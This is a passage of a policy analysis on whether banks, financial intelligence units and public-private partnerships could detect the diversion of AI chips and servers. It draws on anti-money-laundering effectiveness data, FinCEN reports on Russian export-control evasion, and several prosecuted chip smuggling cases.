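The best-known critique of the anti-money laundering system is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which argues that the system has an impact of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances. According to his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times the amount intercepted.

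Pol concedes that the underlying data are poor and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody knows the amount of criminal money to within a factor of two, and the uncertainty may be much larger. But even if Pol's estimate of the recovered share were ten times too low, the true share would be only 1 per cent. Official bodies have since reported similarly poor results. The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, reports an estimate by Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime that authorities confiscate less than 1 per cent of criminal proceeds. FATF said in 2025 that more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions had low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets.

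Pol also complains that governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so they can't tell whether the policy has failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly found that the effectiveness of American efforts against illicit finance is unknown, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The agencies had no overarching joint goal and did not collect the information needed to judge their performance. This verdict is milder than Pol's, but sceptics can reasonably argue that, after more than thirty years and such large costs, it is up to the system's defenders to produce the evidence.

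### Twenty-three jurisdictions compared

The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) compares FIUs in the 23 jurisdictions of its Europe II group. These include the UK, Switzerland, Ukraine, Türkiye and Israel, but no member of the European Union and no major chip-making or chip-trading centre in Asia. The FIUs of Azerbaijan and Gibraltar led the work. They took the latest evaluation of each jurisdiction by FATF or its regional sister body MONEYVAL, sorted the findings and recommendations by theme, and looked at which themes recurred at each level of performance.

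The evaluators graded each jurisdiction on how well its authorities cooperate with other countries and how well they use financial intelligence at home.

| Grade | Improvements still needed | International cooperation | Use of financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | 1 | 1 |
| Substantial | Moderate | 14 | 5 |
| Moderate | Major | 8 | 15 |
| Low | Fundamental | 0 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 23 jurisdictions received one of the top two grades for international cooperation, which is better than the sceptics' case would suggest. This region may be better than most, since *Boosting the FATF's Global Asset Recovery Responses*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that less than a third of countries reached those grades for cooperation. The sceptics have better evidence in the last column, where 17 of the 23 jurisdictions needed major or fundamental improvements.

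Gibraltar and the Isle of Man both got a substantial grade for cooperation and a low one for using financial intelligence. If the front company in the hypothetical purchase were registered in such a place, the FIU might answer a foreign request well while the local police did nothing with its findings. Britain's result is also a problem for supporters of partnerships. Its December 2018 evaluation praised JMLIT as an example of best practice but gave the country only a moderate grade for using financial intelligence.

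The Egmont Group's analysis names several causes:

- **Weak reports.** Some banks file defensively, and businesses outside finance, such as lawyers and estate agents, often report badly because nobody has told them what to look for.
- **Too few people and poor technology.** Many units can't analyse reports in depth, and they lose expertise when staff leave.
- **Little use by police.** In the weakest systems, police don't give priority to cases that come from the FIU. They also rarely open a financial investigation when the underlying crime took place abroad.
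- **Slow or passive cooperation.** Some units take months to answer a foreign request, have no method for ranking urgent ones, or seldom volunteer information.

The first cause is probably the easiest to fix. Representatives of American financial institutions told GAO (2024) that more updates on priority threats and tips on writing SARs would help them identify and report suspicious activity. Police neglect of foreign crimes is a more serious problem for chips, because the front company in B may have broken no law there except by helping to breach another country's export rules.

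The comparison uses evaluations from December 2015 to December 2024, so some describe FIUs as they were a decade ago. The Egmont Group also warns that 15 jurisdictions share one grade for the use of intelligence, which makes it hard to tell which weaknesses explain the grades. Pol argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that FATF's method labels activities as outcomes. On this view, a country could earn a high grade for sending police many good reports even if crime had not fallen.

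### What the partnerships' statistics measure

Public-private partnerships are meant to fix weak reports, but Dolan and Bergin found no comprehensive, independent evaluation of any of them. The partnerships' own representatives often conduct the existing assessments. Most sources that claim arrests or seizures don't explain how they attributed them to shared information.

Suppose detectives ask a partnership about a suspect, a bank finds an account they didn't know about, and they arrest the suspect a month later. The partnership can count both the account and the arrest. But the detectives might have found the same account through a court order, perhaps a few weeks later, and made the same arrest. The partnership's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which JMLIT's totals of arrests and accounts don't measure.

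Investigators bring a partnership the cases they think bank records will help with, and its members decide where to put their effort. This is a sensible way to run an investigation, but it makes the results look better than they would be for an average case. A comparison group would help, and a partnership with more suitable cases than it can handle could create one by choosing among them by lot and comparing the results with those of the cases it turned away.

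Activity can also grow much faster than results. Hong Kong's Fraud and Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce is a partnership between police, regulators and banks. The number of STRs based on its intelligence reportedly quadrupled in 2024, while the amount of criminal money confiscated rose by 34 per cent. The gap may narrow, because courts often confiscate money years after the report that led to it. But publishing only the first figure would make a partnership seem far more successful than publishing only the second.

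The sums are modest for the number of institutions involved. JMLIT's £47.2 million for 2025/26 averages less than £240,000 for each of its more than 200 members. The Hong Kong taskforce helped freeze or confiscate about $51 million in 2023, or about $1.8 million for each of its 28 retail banks. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the staff whom banks and public bodies assign to this work, but that figure is hard to find. The Dutch partnership, for instance, has no public budget of its own, so the participating agencies fund it from their existing budgets.

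The legal scholar Benjamin Vogel suggests that banks may already report enough, and that the record may be poor because authorities lack the people to assess the reports. If so, governments would do better to hire analysts than to set up new forums. Another critic, whom Dolan and Bergin cite as Fisher, suggests making good-quality reporting a legal duty with stricter penalties. This could easily backfire if Takáts is right, because banks that fear larger fines may file even more reports defensively.

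### Privileged access

Most partnerships include only a small fraction of the firms that must file STRs, and large banks tend to dominate them because they can spare the staff. Some also require vetting. A fintech representative told researchers that JMLIT had considered many companies too small to take part. Most firms covered by British anti-money-laundering law are still outside JMLIT.

Members of a partnership learn what the authorities are worried about, while competitors outside it may not. Public officials told the European Commission that some of this information could give members a commercial advantage. Vogel worries that a few large banks could steer a partnership towards the crimes that cost them money and away from those that matter most to the public. Such a partnership would probably neglect diverted AI hardware, which costs the banks nothing.

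Critics also worry that voluntary sharing could help banks avoid punishment. A bank that volunteers information chooses which records to share, whereas a court order specifies what it must produce. Fisher points out that a bank could use this freedom to conceal its poor checks on a customer or its own complicity. Regulators may also be reluctant to punish a bank that has become a useful source, and lawyers at one firm have listed a lower risk of enforcement action among the reasons for a bank to join. Dolan and Bergin cite no case in which a regulator treated a partner leniently, so this concern is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

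In the invented purchase, the bank in B might have released two earlier payments for the same front company without asking questions. If it then became suspicious of the third, it would have to decide whether to volunteer information that exposed its mistake.

### How supporters reply

Supporters say that confiscated money is the wrong measure of intelligence. A report can identify a suspect's business partner, rule out an innocent person or show detectives which bank to approach, and none of this appears in Pol's 0.1 per cent. Reports rarely started an investigation, but according to FinCEN, 88.6 per cent of the cases IRS investigators opened in fiscal year 2025 had at least one report on the main subject, and the investigators searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases.

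The 88.6 per cent figure somewhat overstates their usefulness. Two-thirds of the main subjects had a report of a large cash transaction, but many legitimate businesses generate these reports too. The existence of a report also doesn't mean it helped. FinCEN's user survey is not much better evidence. About 90 per cent of respondents said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

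Anthony accepts that investigators use the reports, but thinks they could get the same information with a warrant once they have a suspect. He recounts that William Fox, a former FinCEN director, was delighted to hear that the FBI used the data, then learned that agents liked it for finding a verified name and address. Anthony compares this to using a phone book. But when a front company holds the account, a verified name behind it may be what the investigator lacks. A warrant also has to go to a particular bank, and searching the reports may be the quickest way to find out which one.

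A second reply is that investigators use reports from partnerships more often than ordinary ones. This is plausible, because the bank knows what the investigator wants, but the evidence is mostly opinion. EFIPPP, the European partnership run from Europol, surveyed seven partnerships, and most said that their work regularly helped criminal investigations, for instance by making formal demands for records more precise. EFIPPP acknowledges that these answers are subjective. Even a solid comparison would favour partnerships simply because police have often chosen the suspect before the bank writes the report.

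The most persuasive reply is that averages over all criminal money are weak evidence about a few valuable targets. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN works with foreign FIUs to stop stolen money after a victim or a bank reports the theft. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen money, and foreign partners froze about half of it, $182.2 million. This rate is not comparable with Pol's 0.1 per cent, because it covers only reported thefts. But it shows that the international channels can work well when an FIU starts with a known crime and a known account.

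### Which criticisms apply to chip purchases

Pol's recovery rate matters little for diverted AI hardware, because the aim is to stop the servers from arriving. If the bank in B holds the $200 million payment and the reseller cancels the order, the system has succeeded even if nobody confiscates anything. Nearly all of the $300 billion compliance bill is also irrelevant, because banks will pay it whether or not they look for chip purchases. The relevant cost is the extra work of investigating false alarms.

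The share of useless reports depends on how rare the purchases are. Suppose that 10,000 young companies in B's region make a large payment abroad in a year, and that ten of them are buying servers for a barred user. If a warning sign catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other companies, banks will receive about 508 alerts, of which 500 are false. By the measure that Europol and the FIU heads used, more than 98 per cent of the resulting reports would be worthless, even though the banks had found eight of the ten purchases. A high share of useless reports is therefore not a strong argument against looking for something rare and important.

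The 508 reports yield little if nobody reads them. This criticism applies fully to chips, and perhaps more strongly than to fraud, because reports on front companies compete for analysts' time with reports that mention victims. Analysts also have to recognise that a case belongs with the export-control agency. Police neglect of foreign offences also weakens chip cases, at least while the main rules are American.

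The measurement problem also applies to AI hardware. If a government issued an alert and received no reports, it couldn't tell whether the alert had deterred buyers, banks had missed them, or there had been none to find. It could test the banks cheaply by setting up a few front companies of its own and seeing whether the banks reported them.

If a future limit on frontier AI covered purchases as small as $500,000, as the draft treaty would, banks would have far more payments to check. A million such payments a year, at the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, would produce about 50,000 false alerts. This would greatly strengthen the sceptics' case against relying on banks to find the purchases. But B's police would be enforcing their own country's law, so they would have less reason to leave the FIU's reports unread.

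## Do these channels notice illegal chip purchases? Evidence from Russia and from AI hardware cases

No government has published a test of whether banks would report a purchase of forbidden AI servers. The closest substitute is evidence from Russia's purchases of controlled electronics after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States tightened its export controls, Russian buyers turned to companies in other countries, and US authorities told banks several times what to look for. FinCEN then analysed the banks' reports. For AI hardware, most of the evidence comes from court papers in a handful of smuggling cases.

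### What American banks reported about Russian buyers

On 28 June 2022, four months after the invasion, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to watch for Russian and Belarusian attempts to evade the new controls (BIS, 2022). According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the alert listed 22 warning signs and covered transshipment, the practice of sending goods through a third country on their way to the real buyer. A supplementary alert on 19 May 2023 covered newer restrictions, including some on semiconductors, and gave more general guidance on how buyers evade controls.

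FinCEN also asked banks to put a key term in any SAR on the subject, so that analysts could find these reports among millions of others. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, covers the 333 reports that used the term between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, and banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 96 per cent of them.

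The 333 reports amount to about six a week from the whole American financial system and average roughly $3 million each. The $1 billion total overstates the trade because it includes uncompleted payments and follow-up reports on the same activity. The count excludes reports that lacked the key term, so it may miss some useful ones. Because banks began using the term only after the first alert, the data can't show how much they would have noticed without the alert.

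The banks listed 1,795 people and companies as subjects, and 976 of them had American addresses. Many of the American companies made or sold electronics, so suspicion often began at the seller's end. In the invented purchase, the seller's bank in D seemed the least likely to notice anything, but the Russian reports suggest that such a bank can do better if it knows what its customer sells and who used to pay for it.

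One American manufacturer of fluid-transfer parts, for instance, received payments from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022, then from a company in Central Asia from October 2022 to January 2023. The bank could see that one payer had replaced another because it had records of the older payments. FinCEN found a similar pattern among other Central Asian companies, many of them subsidiaries or affiliates of Russian firms. These companies bought electronic components and aircraft parts from suppliers that had previously dealt with the related Russian firms.

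Some banks also saw several steps of a purchase. Payments often passed through accounts that American banks hold for foreign banks. One report described a network of at least four Turkish entities and others in China, Hong Kong and Russia. This is encouraging for tracing chip purchases, because a large New York bank might handle all three transfers in the invented purchase.

However, the banks usually couldn't tell what anyone was buying, because most payment details did not specify the item. They worked out the company's industry from their own customer records or from public sources. One bank reported an electronics retailer in the United Arab Emirates that dealt with companies in unrelated industries in Azerbaijan, Estonia, Serbia and elsewhere, but the bank could not determine what the payments were for. A bank looking for AI servers in the same way might learn that a customer was buying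 computers, but not whether those computers needed a licence.

### What followed from the reports

FinCEN says that the reports helped BIS agents open new investigations and strengthen existing ones, and that some of this work led to the detention and seizure of exports. BIS also used the reports to add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. This is better evidence that the reports were useful than most FIUs offer, because FinCEN names the agency that used them and describes how. But FinCEN gives no number of investigations, seizures or listings, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 333 reports helped. BIS also co-wrote the alerts, so it had some interest in their success.

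The American reports cover only what American institutions saw. In March 2022, FinCEN and the FIUs of nine allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia, formed a working group to share intelligence on Russian sanctions evasion. These governments had imposed their own sanctions, so their FIUs had good reason to answer each other's requests. Outside the United States and Russia, the addresses in the American reports were most often in China (130), Hong Kong (126), Turkey (49) and the United Arab Emirates (43), none of which had an FIU in the group.

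Britain also warned its banks, and the National Economic Crime Centre's Red alerts for 2025/26 still included one on the evasion of trade sanctions on Russia. Three years of warnings in several countries had evidently not ended the trade. Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion* describes FinCEN's findings as further confirmation that Russian importers could get around the controls. Trade statistics broadly support this, showing that Russia kept importing controlled electronics in large quantities, much of them through China and Hong Kong, although it generally paid more for them than before the war.

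The higher price does limit buyers, since a fixed budget buys a third fewer controlled chips if each costs 50% more. But middlemen's fees, nervous exporters and customs seizures all push up prices, and no published figure separates their effect from that of the bank reports. Paying more might not matter much to a buyer of AI servers with a large budget. It would matter more under a strict limit on frontier AI, where the likely violators include researchers with little money.

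### What banks know about AI chips

On 6 November 2023, thirteen months after the United States began restricting AI chip exports, FinCEN and BIS issued a notice to American banks, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), that covered buyers anywhere in the world. It introduced a new key term for reports on export-control evasion outside the Russian context. It also listed AI chips and graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use, among the technologies that banks should look for in descriptions of goods.

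The notice lists general warning signs, including goods that do not fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer who pays far above the market price, a payment from a known transshipment point, and a last-minute change in the payment's route. These could apply to AI servers as easily as to aircraft parts, but a bank would have to know a fair amount about the server trade to use them. Few bank employees, for example, could say whether $7 million is a reasonable price for 27 servers.

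BIS published warning signs specific to AI chips in May 2025, but addressed them to companies that sell the chips. Some would need little change for banks, which usually have a customer's address and founding date on file from account opening. BIS tells sellers to be wary of a customer with only a residential address, an end user whose address is a law office or a virtual office, and a customer at or near the address of a company on a sanctions or export-control list. It also tells them to check whether the customer was founded after October 2022.

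The two signs in Morrison Foerster's guide are meant for banks, but they are a law firm's advice to clients. FinCEN does issue alerts about particular kinds of front company, such as its May 2026 alert on those that Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses to evade sanctions. For AI hardware, the November 2023 notice appears to be the closest that American banks have to an official typology. FinCEN doesn't appear to have published an analysis of the reports that followed it, so there is no equivalent of the 333.

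### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper has one of the fullest public records of payments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors announced the case in December and charged two other men, who have pleaded not guilty.

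The scheme involved about 7,000 chips, nearly the same number as the invented purchase. Hao Global bought from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China, which drew on the court papers. Lenovo says its customer lied about its identity and paperwork, and the court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part.

Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Hsu received money from Chinese sources through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The first order, in October 2024, was $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that can each hold up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an American user. A courier collected them in North Carolina in November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, and nobody seems to have stopped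 them.

For the next order, a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips with a full price of $55.6 million. Hao Global's bank could therefore have seen money arrive from a logistics company and leave for a computer maker within two days. It had also received the worldwide notice more than a year earlier. Whether it asked questions or filed a SAR is not public.

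BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after Hao Global's first purchase. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods, but the published accounts do not explain why the agents chose that shipment. The smugglers then moved their goods through warehouses around New York. In early May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent two days later and soon removed the chips.

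The Wire China could not establish who had tipped off the agents. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that somebody reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". He points to a bill in Congress that would encourage people to report export-control violations, and he would like BIS to pay them a share of the penalty. Tips are a serious alternative to financial intelligence for catching chip purchases, because a warehouse worker who sees Nvidia boxes knows what the goods are, while a bank sees only a payment.

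### A sale that the supplier stopped

In another case, the seller and the chipmaker asked questions before any servers left the country. Prosecutors in Georgia charged three people in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company in October 2023, in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. In January 2024, that person allegedly transferred more than $20 million to the seller as part payment.

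Later that month, as the supplier prepared a compliance review, the person who had placed the order asked the supplier to add two other people to the email thread. The supplier noticed that one of them had a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied in, which it called "odd". In February, the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, and so did a second attempt in April 2024 to buy 500 servers through another Thai company.

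The supplier could notice this because it had the order, the end-user paperwork and the buyer's emails. The bank that handled the $20 million may have had none of them. The supplier's review began only after the part payment, so a bank that questioned the transfer could have raised the alarm slightly earlier. But this supplier had a reason to look at every large order for controlled servers, and its review worked without any financial intelligence.

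### Thousands of dummy servers

A seller's checks are weaker if its own staff help the buyer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people over a much larger scheme, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that a company in South East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 while falsely presenting itself as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

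*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. The defendants are a co-founder who sat on its board, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor who worked as a broker. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has since admitted breaking the export rules, while the co-founder denies the charges.

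The manufacturer's compliance team was one of the scheme's targets. By the time the manufacturer audited the purchases in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and the real servers were already in China. They later staged some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first made the authorities suspicious.

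They don't describe the payments either, but payment records might have helped most in this case. The inspectors wanted to know whether the company in South East Asia was the end user. A company that intended to keep $2.5 billion worth of servers would need investors, lenders or a large income to pay for them. If Chinese customers had paid instead, their money should have appeared in the company's accounts, directly or through brokers, around the time of each order. The FIU in its country could have asked the bank for those statements, and FinCEN could have requested them on behalf of BIS, but only if somebody already suspected the company.

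### Shipping companies that paid for servers

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a computer business near Los Angeles. Lui allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). One order, for 27 servers, cost about $7.6 million.

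According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024, an average of over $17 million a month. Shipping companies normally carry other people's goods and have little obvious need for so many AI servers. The warning signs in the November 2023 notice, which American banks had received about two months before the first of these payments, include both a payer from a likely transshipment point and goods that do not fit the buyer's business.

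This is therefore the closest the public record comes to a test of a briefed bank, but the result is unclear. The payments continued for about ten months, and the arrest came almost two years after the last one. The bank may never have reported them, or it may have done so and nobody followed up for a long time. Agents may also have let the payments continue while they collected evidence. Only a failure to report would count against briefing banks. A neglected report would support the sceptics, and a covert investigation would be a success.

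Lui is also charged with conspiracy to commit money laundering. According to CyberScoop, so are some of the four people charged in November 2025 over an alleged conspiracy to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand. These charges suggest that investigators studied the payments closely at some stage, but not that a payment first alerted them. They also show that American prosecutors can charge people with laundering over payments for smuggled chips, even though the buyers may have obtained the money legally.

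### Singapore

The best-known prosecution outside the United States began in Singapore in February 2025, when the authorities charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the government said they might contain Nvidia chips. An anonymous tip reportedly started the investigation.

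Singapore is a good place to look for an early bank report because its banks already share information about suspicious customers through COSMIC. According to the public explanation, however, the case there began with a tip. The offence was lying to a supplier, so the authorities also needed to know what the accused had told the supplier, which bank records wouldn't show.

### How often did a bank report come first?

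| Case | Hardware and dates | Payments on the public record | What stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, charged March 2026 | 750 servers for about $170 million (October 2023), then 500 more (April 2024), neither sale completed | Over $20 million from one defendant to the supplier | Checks by the supplier and the chipmaker |
| EarthMade, charged September 2026 | Over $300 million, 2023 to 2024 | Over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | Unknown |
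| Operation Gatekeeper, announced December 2025 | At least $160 million, October 2024 to May 2025 | Over $50 million from China, partly through accounts in South East Asia | A detained shipment, then a tip |
| New York, charged March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought in 2024 and 2025, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore, charged February 2025 | About $390 million | Unknown | Reportedly an anonymous tip |

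None of these five cases is publicly known to have started with a bank report. This is limited evidence that banks missed the purchases, because American law generally forbids banks and officials to disclose that a SAR exists. Investigators who start from a SAR can describe in court the bank records they obtain later, but not the SAR itself. The triggers in the EarthMade and New York cases could easily have been SARs. Even the Atlanta detention could have followed one, since agents need some reason to open a particular crate.

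Five cases are also too few to show that banks do worse on chips than on tax, even if the full record were public and none of the cases had begun with a bank report. If reports started 11.7 per cent of chip cases, the same share as for the American tax authority's criminal investigations, and the cases were independent, the chance that none of the five began with a report would be about 54 per cent (0.883^5).

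A bank very likely filed a SAR about at least one of these companies, since their payments were so large. The important question is whether anyone read the reports before a shipment left. BIS, the agency that would act on them, is small. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is quoted in CyberScoop describing "chronic underresourcing" at BIS and noting that a single shipment of advanced chips has cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. The Wire China reports that BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025.

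Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample. Including purchases that nobody noticed would make the channels look worse, while including those that ended without a prosecution because a bank refused a transfer or closed an account would make the channels look better.

### Why Russian purchases were easier to notice

After February 2022, American banks had good reason to check almost any electronics payment linked to Russia. Payments in the AI hardware cases were harder to single out because they often came from Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, where many companies buy servers legally. A bank that questioned every such payment would mostly bother honest customers.

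Russian firms had also dealt openly with many of their suppliers before the war, so a bank could compare the new payer with the old one, as it did with the manufacturer of fluid-transfer parts. A company founded to buy AI chips has no such history. Its newness is a warning sign, but a weaker one, because most new companies are honest.

However, chip payments are much larger. The EarthMade, Gatekeeper and New York cases together involve about $970 million of hardware, including some attempted exports. That is nearly as much as the suspicious activity in all 333 Russian reports, from only three schemes. An analyst would find it easier to detect three schemes through a few dozen very large payments than to find hundreds of small component purchases, provided the analyst knew which payments were for servers.

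Much of the money also reached companies in the United States. Hao Global and EarthMade received large sums from abroad, and because they were American businesses, FinCEN could look at their accounts without asking a foreign FIU. These conditions were fairly favourable for financial intelligence, but according to the public record, the detections still came from a shipping inspection and a tip. The New York case, in which the buyer was in South East Asia, is closer to the invented purchase and would have depended much more on foreign banks and FIUs.

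On balance, the Russian evidence suggests that banks notice illegal trade when officials tell them clearly what to look for, and the chip cases give no good reason to think that they notice it otherwise. The Georgia case shows that sellers have so far been better placed than banks to notice a false end user, but the New York case is a reason not to rely on sellers alone.

### The Senate hearing of December 2026

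On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Earlier in the year, an Nvidia spokesperson had told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter". The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, and Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

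The admission confirms that smuggling happens, which the court cases had already made hard to deny. It did not include an amount, and a manufacturer several sales away from the final buyer may not know the amount. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The inquiry is continuing, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS, if the secretary does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

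In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. None of the five prosecutions centres on this problem. Remote use can also be compute diversion, but only data and money cross a border, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect and informants have no warehouse to describe. The evidence is mostly in the cloud provider's records and the customer's rental payments. Payments could therefore matter more here than in smuggling, but to a bank they look like any other company's computing bills.

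### What this evidence means for a future limit

All of these cases concern rules that depend on who the buyer is and where the goods are going. Banks in the Russian case started by looking at a particular country, and banks in the chip cases at least had foreign money moving through unlikely companies. Banks would lose these clues under a limit on frontier AI that applied in every signatory country, because a forbidden buyer could be a local company ordering from a local supplier. If a university spin-off bought seventeen H100s in its own city, one more than the draft treaty would let it keep outside a monitored facility, its bank would see no suspect country and no foreign money.

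The Russian reports averaged only about $3 million, which suggests that banks can notice modest sums. Those payments drew attention because of their connection with Russia, so a treaty would need to create some other connection for banks to look for. It could require sellers to register every buyer of controlled chips and let banks check the register. A payment of any size to a server supplier from an unregistered company would then stand out, much as a payment from Moscow did in 2022.

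## Would the countries on the route answer?

Suppose the bank in B notices the front company, and B's FIU asks C's FIU about the reseller. C's FIU must first decide whether its own law lets it help. The Egmont Group's Principles oblige it to cooperate only on money laundering, predicate offences and terrorist financing, so whether it has to answer depends largely on whether C treats diverting servers as a predicate offence.

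### The legal test

The FATF glossary sets a minimum of 21 "designated categories of offences" that every country must treat as predicate offences, from drug trafficking and murder to insider trading. The list does not include breaches of export controls or the financing of weapons proliferation. The closest category is smuggling. FATF lets each country define these crimes in its own terms, so C could count the unlicensed export of servers as smuggling, or it could limit smuggling to the evasion of customs duty. Countries may also go beyond the minimum, and some treat every crime as a predicate offence.

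American controls create a further difficulty because they still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A reseller that ships servers from C to A without an American licence may break American law, but everything it does happens in C, so C's authorities will ask whether it broke C's law. FATF requires countries to recognise a crime committed abroad only if the same conduct would have been a predicate offence at home.

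The table applies this test to six places that appear in the chip cases or the Russian trade. The last column is based on a reading of the statutes, since courts have rarely ruled on AI chips.

| Place | Joined the Egmont Group | Which crimes are predicate offences | Does a breach of its own strategic export controls count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1996 | All indictable (more serious) offences | Yes |
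| Taiwan | 1998 | Offences with a minimum sentence of six months, and some others by name | Doubtful |
| Thailand | 2001 | A list that includes customs smuggling | Doubtful |
| Singapore | 2002 | A list | Probably |
| United Arab Emirates | 2002 | All felonies and misdemeanours | Yes |
| Malaysia | 2003 | A list | Probably |

None of the six treats a breach of American controls as a predicate offence in itself. Their own control lists mostly follow multilateral agreements, and the American limits on AI chips are stricter. A server can therefore need an American licence but not a Hong Kong one. Hong Kong's government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries.

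Malaysia has moved closest to the American position. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips or moves them through the country. A reseller that ships servers on to a barred buyer without telling the ministry now breaks Malaysian law too. Taiwan took a narrower step in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies that its exporters need a permit to supply.

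B's analysts are more likely to get an answer if they describe the suspected breach in terms of C's law. Malaysia's FIU has a much better reason to answer a question about a missing Malaysian permit than one about a missing American licence.

### When another offence fits

Singapore's server case shows a way around the problem. Prosecutors there charged the defendants with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers, so they did not need to enforce American law. Fraud is on FATF's list, and every FIU on the route should be able to exchange information about it. Forgery, smuggling and corruption are also on the list, and could apply if somebody faked an end-user statement, misdescribed the goods to customs, or bribed an employee of the seller to ignore the diversion.

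A Canadian court accepted similar reasoning in 2020, in the extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief. The United States accused Meng of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Meng's lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions, which Canada did not share. The judge held that the essence of the alleged conduct was fraud, which is a crime in both countries, and that the sanctions helped explain why the lie could have harmed the bank. An FIU in C could reason the same way about a lie to a distributor.

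However, a request based on fraud needs evidence of a lie. B's FIU may never see the end-user statement, so the request would more naturally come from D. Such a request also fails if nobody lied. The reseller in C might have honestly bought servers for stock and later sold them to the front company without asking questions.

### Who is missing from the network

All six places in the table belong to the Egmont Group, as do Macau, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Mainland China and Vietnam are not on its member list, and none of the four financial intelligence units admitted in July 2026 is from a place on a known chip route. The Hong Kong and Macau units can answer requests about banks in their own territories but not about banks in Shanghai.

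China has an FIU, which is part of its central bank, and is a full member of FATF. Observers usually attribute its absence from the Egmont Group to Taiwan's membership. An investigator who wants information from a country outside the network still has several options:

- **A bilateral agreement.** Two units can sign a memorandum and exchange information directly. FinCEN signed one with the Chinese unit in December 2015, so the Americans have had a formal channel to Beijing for years.
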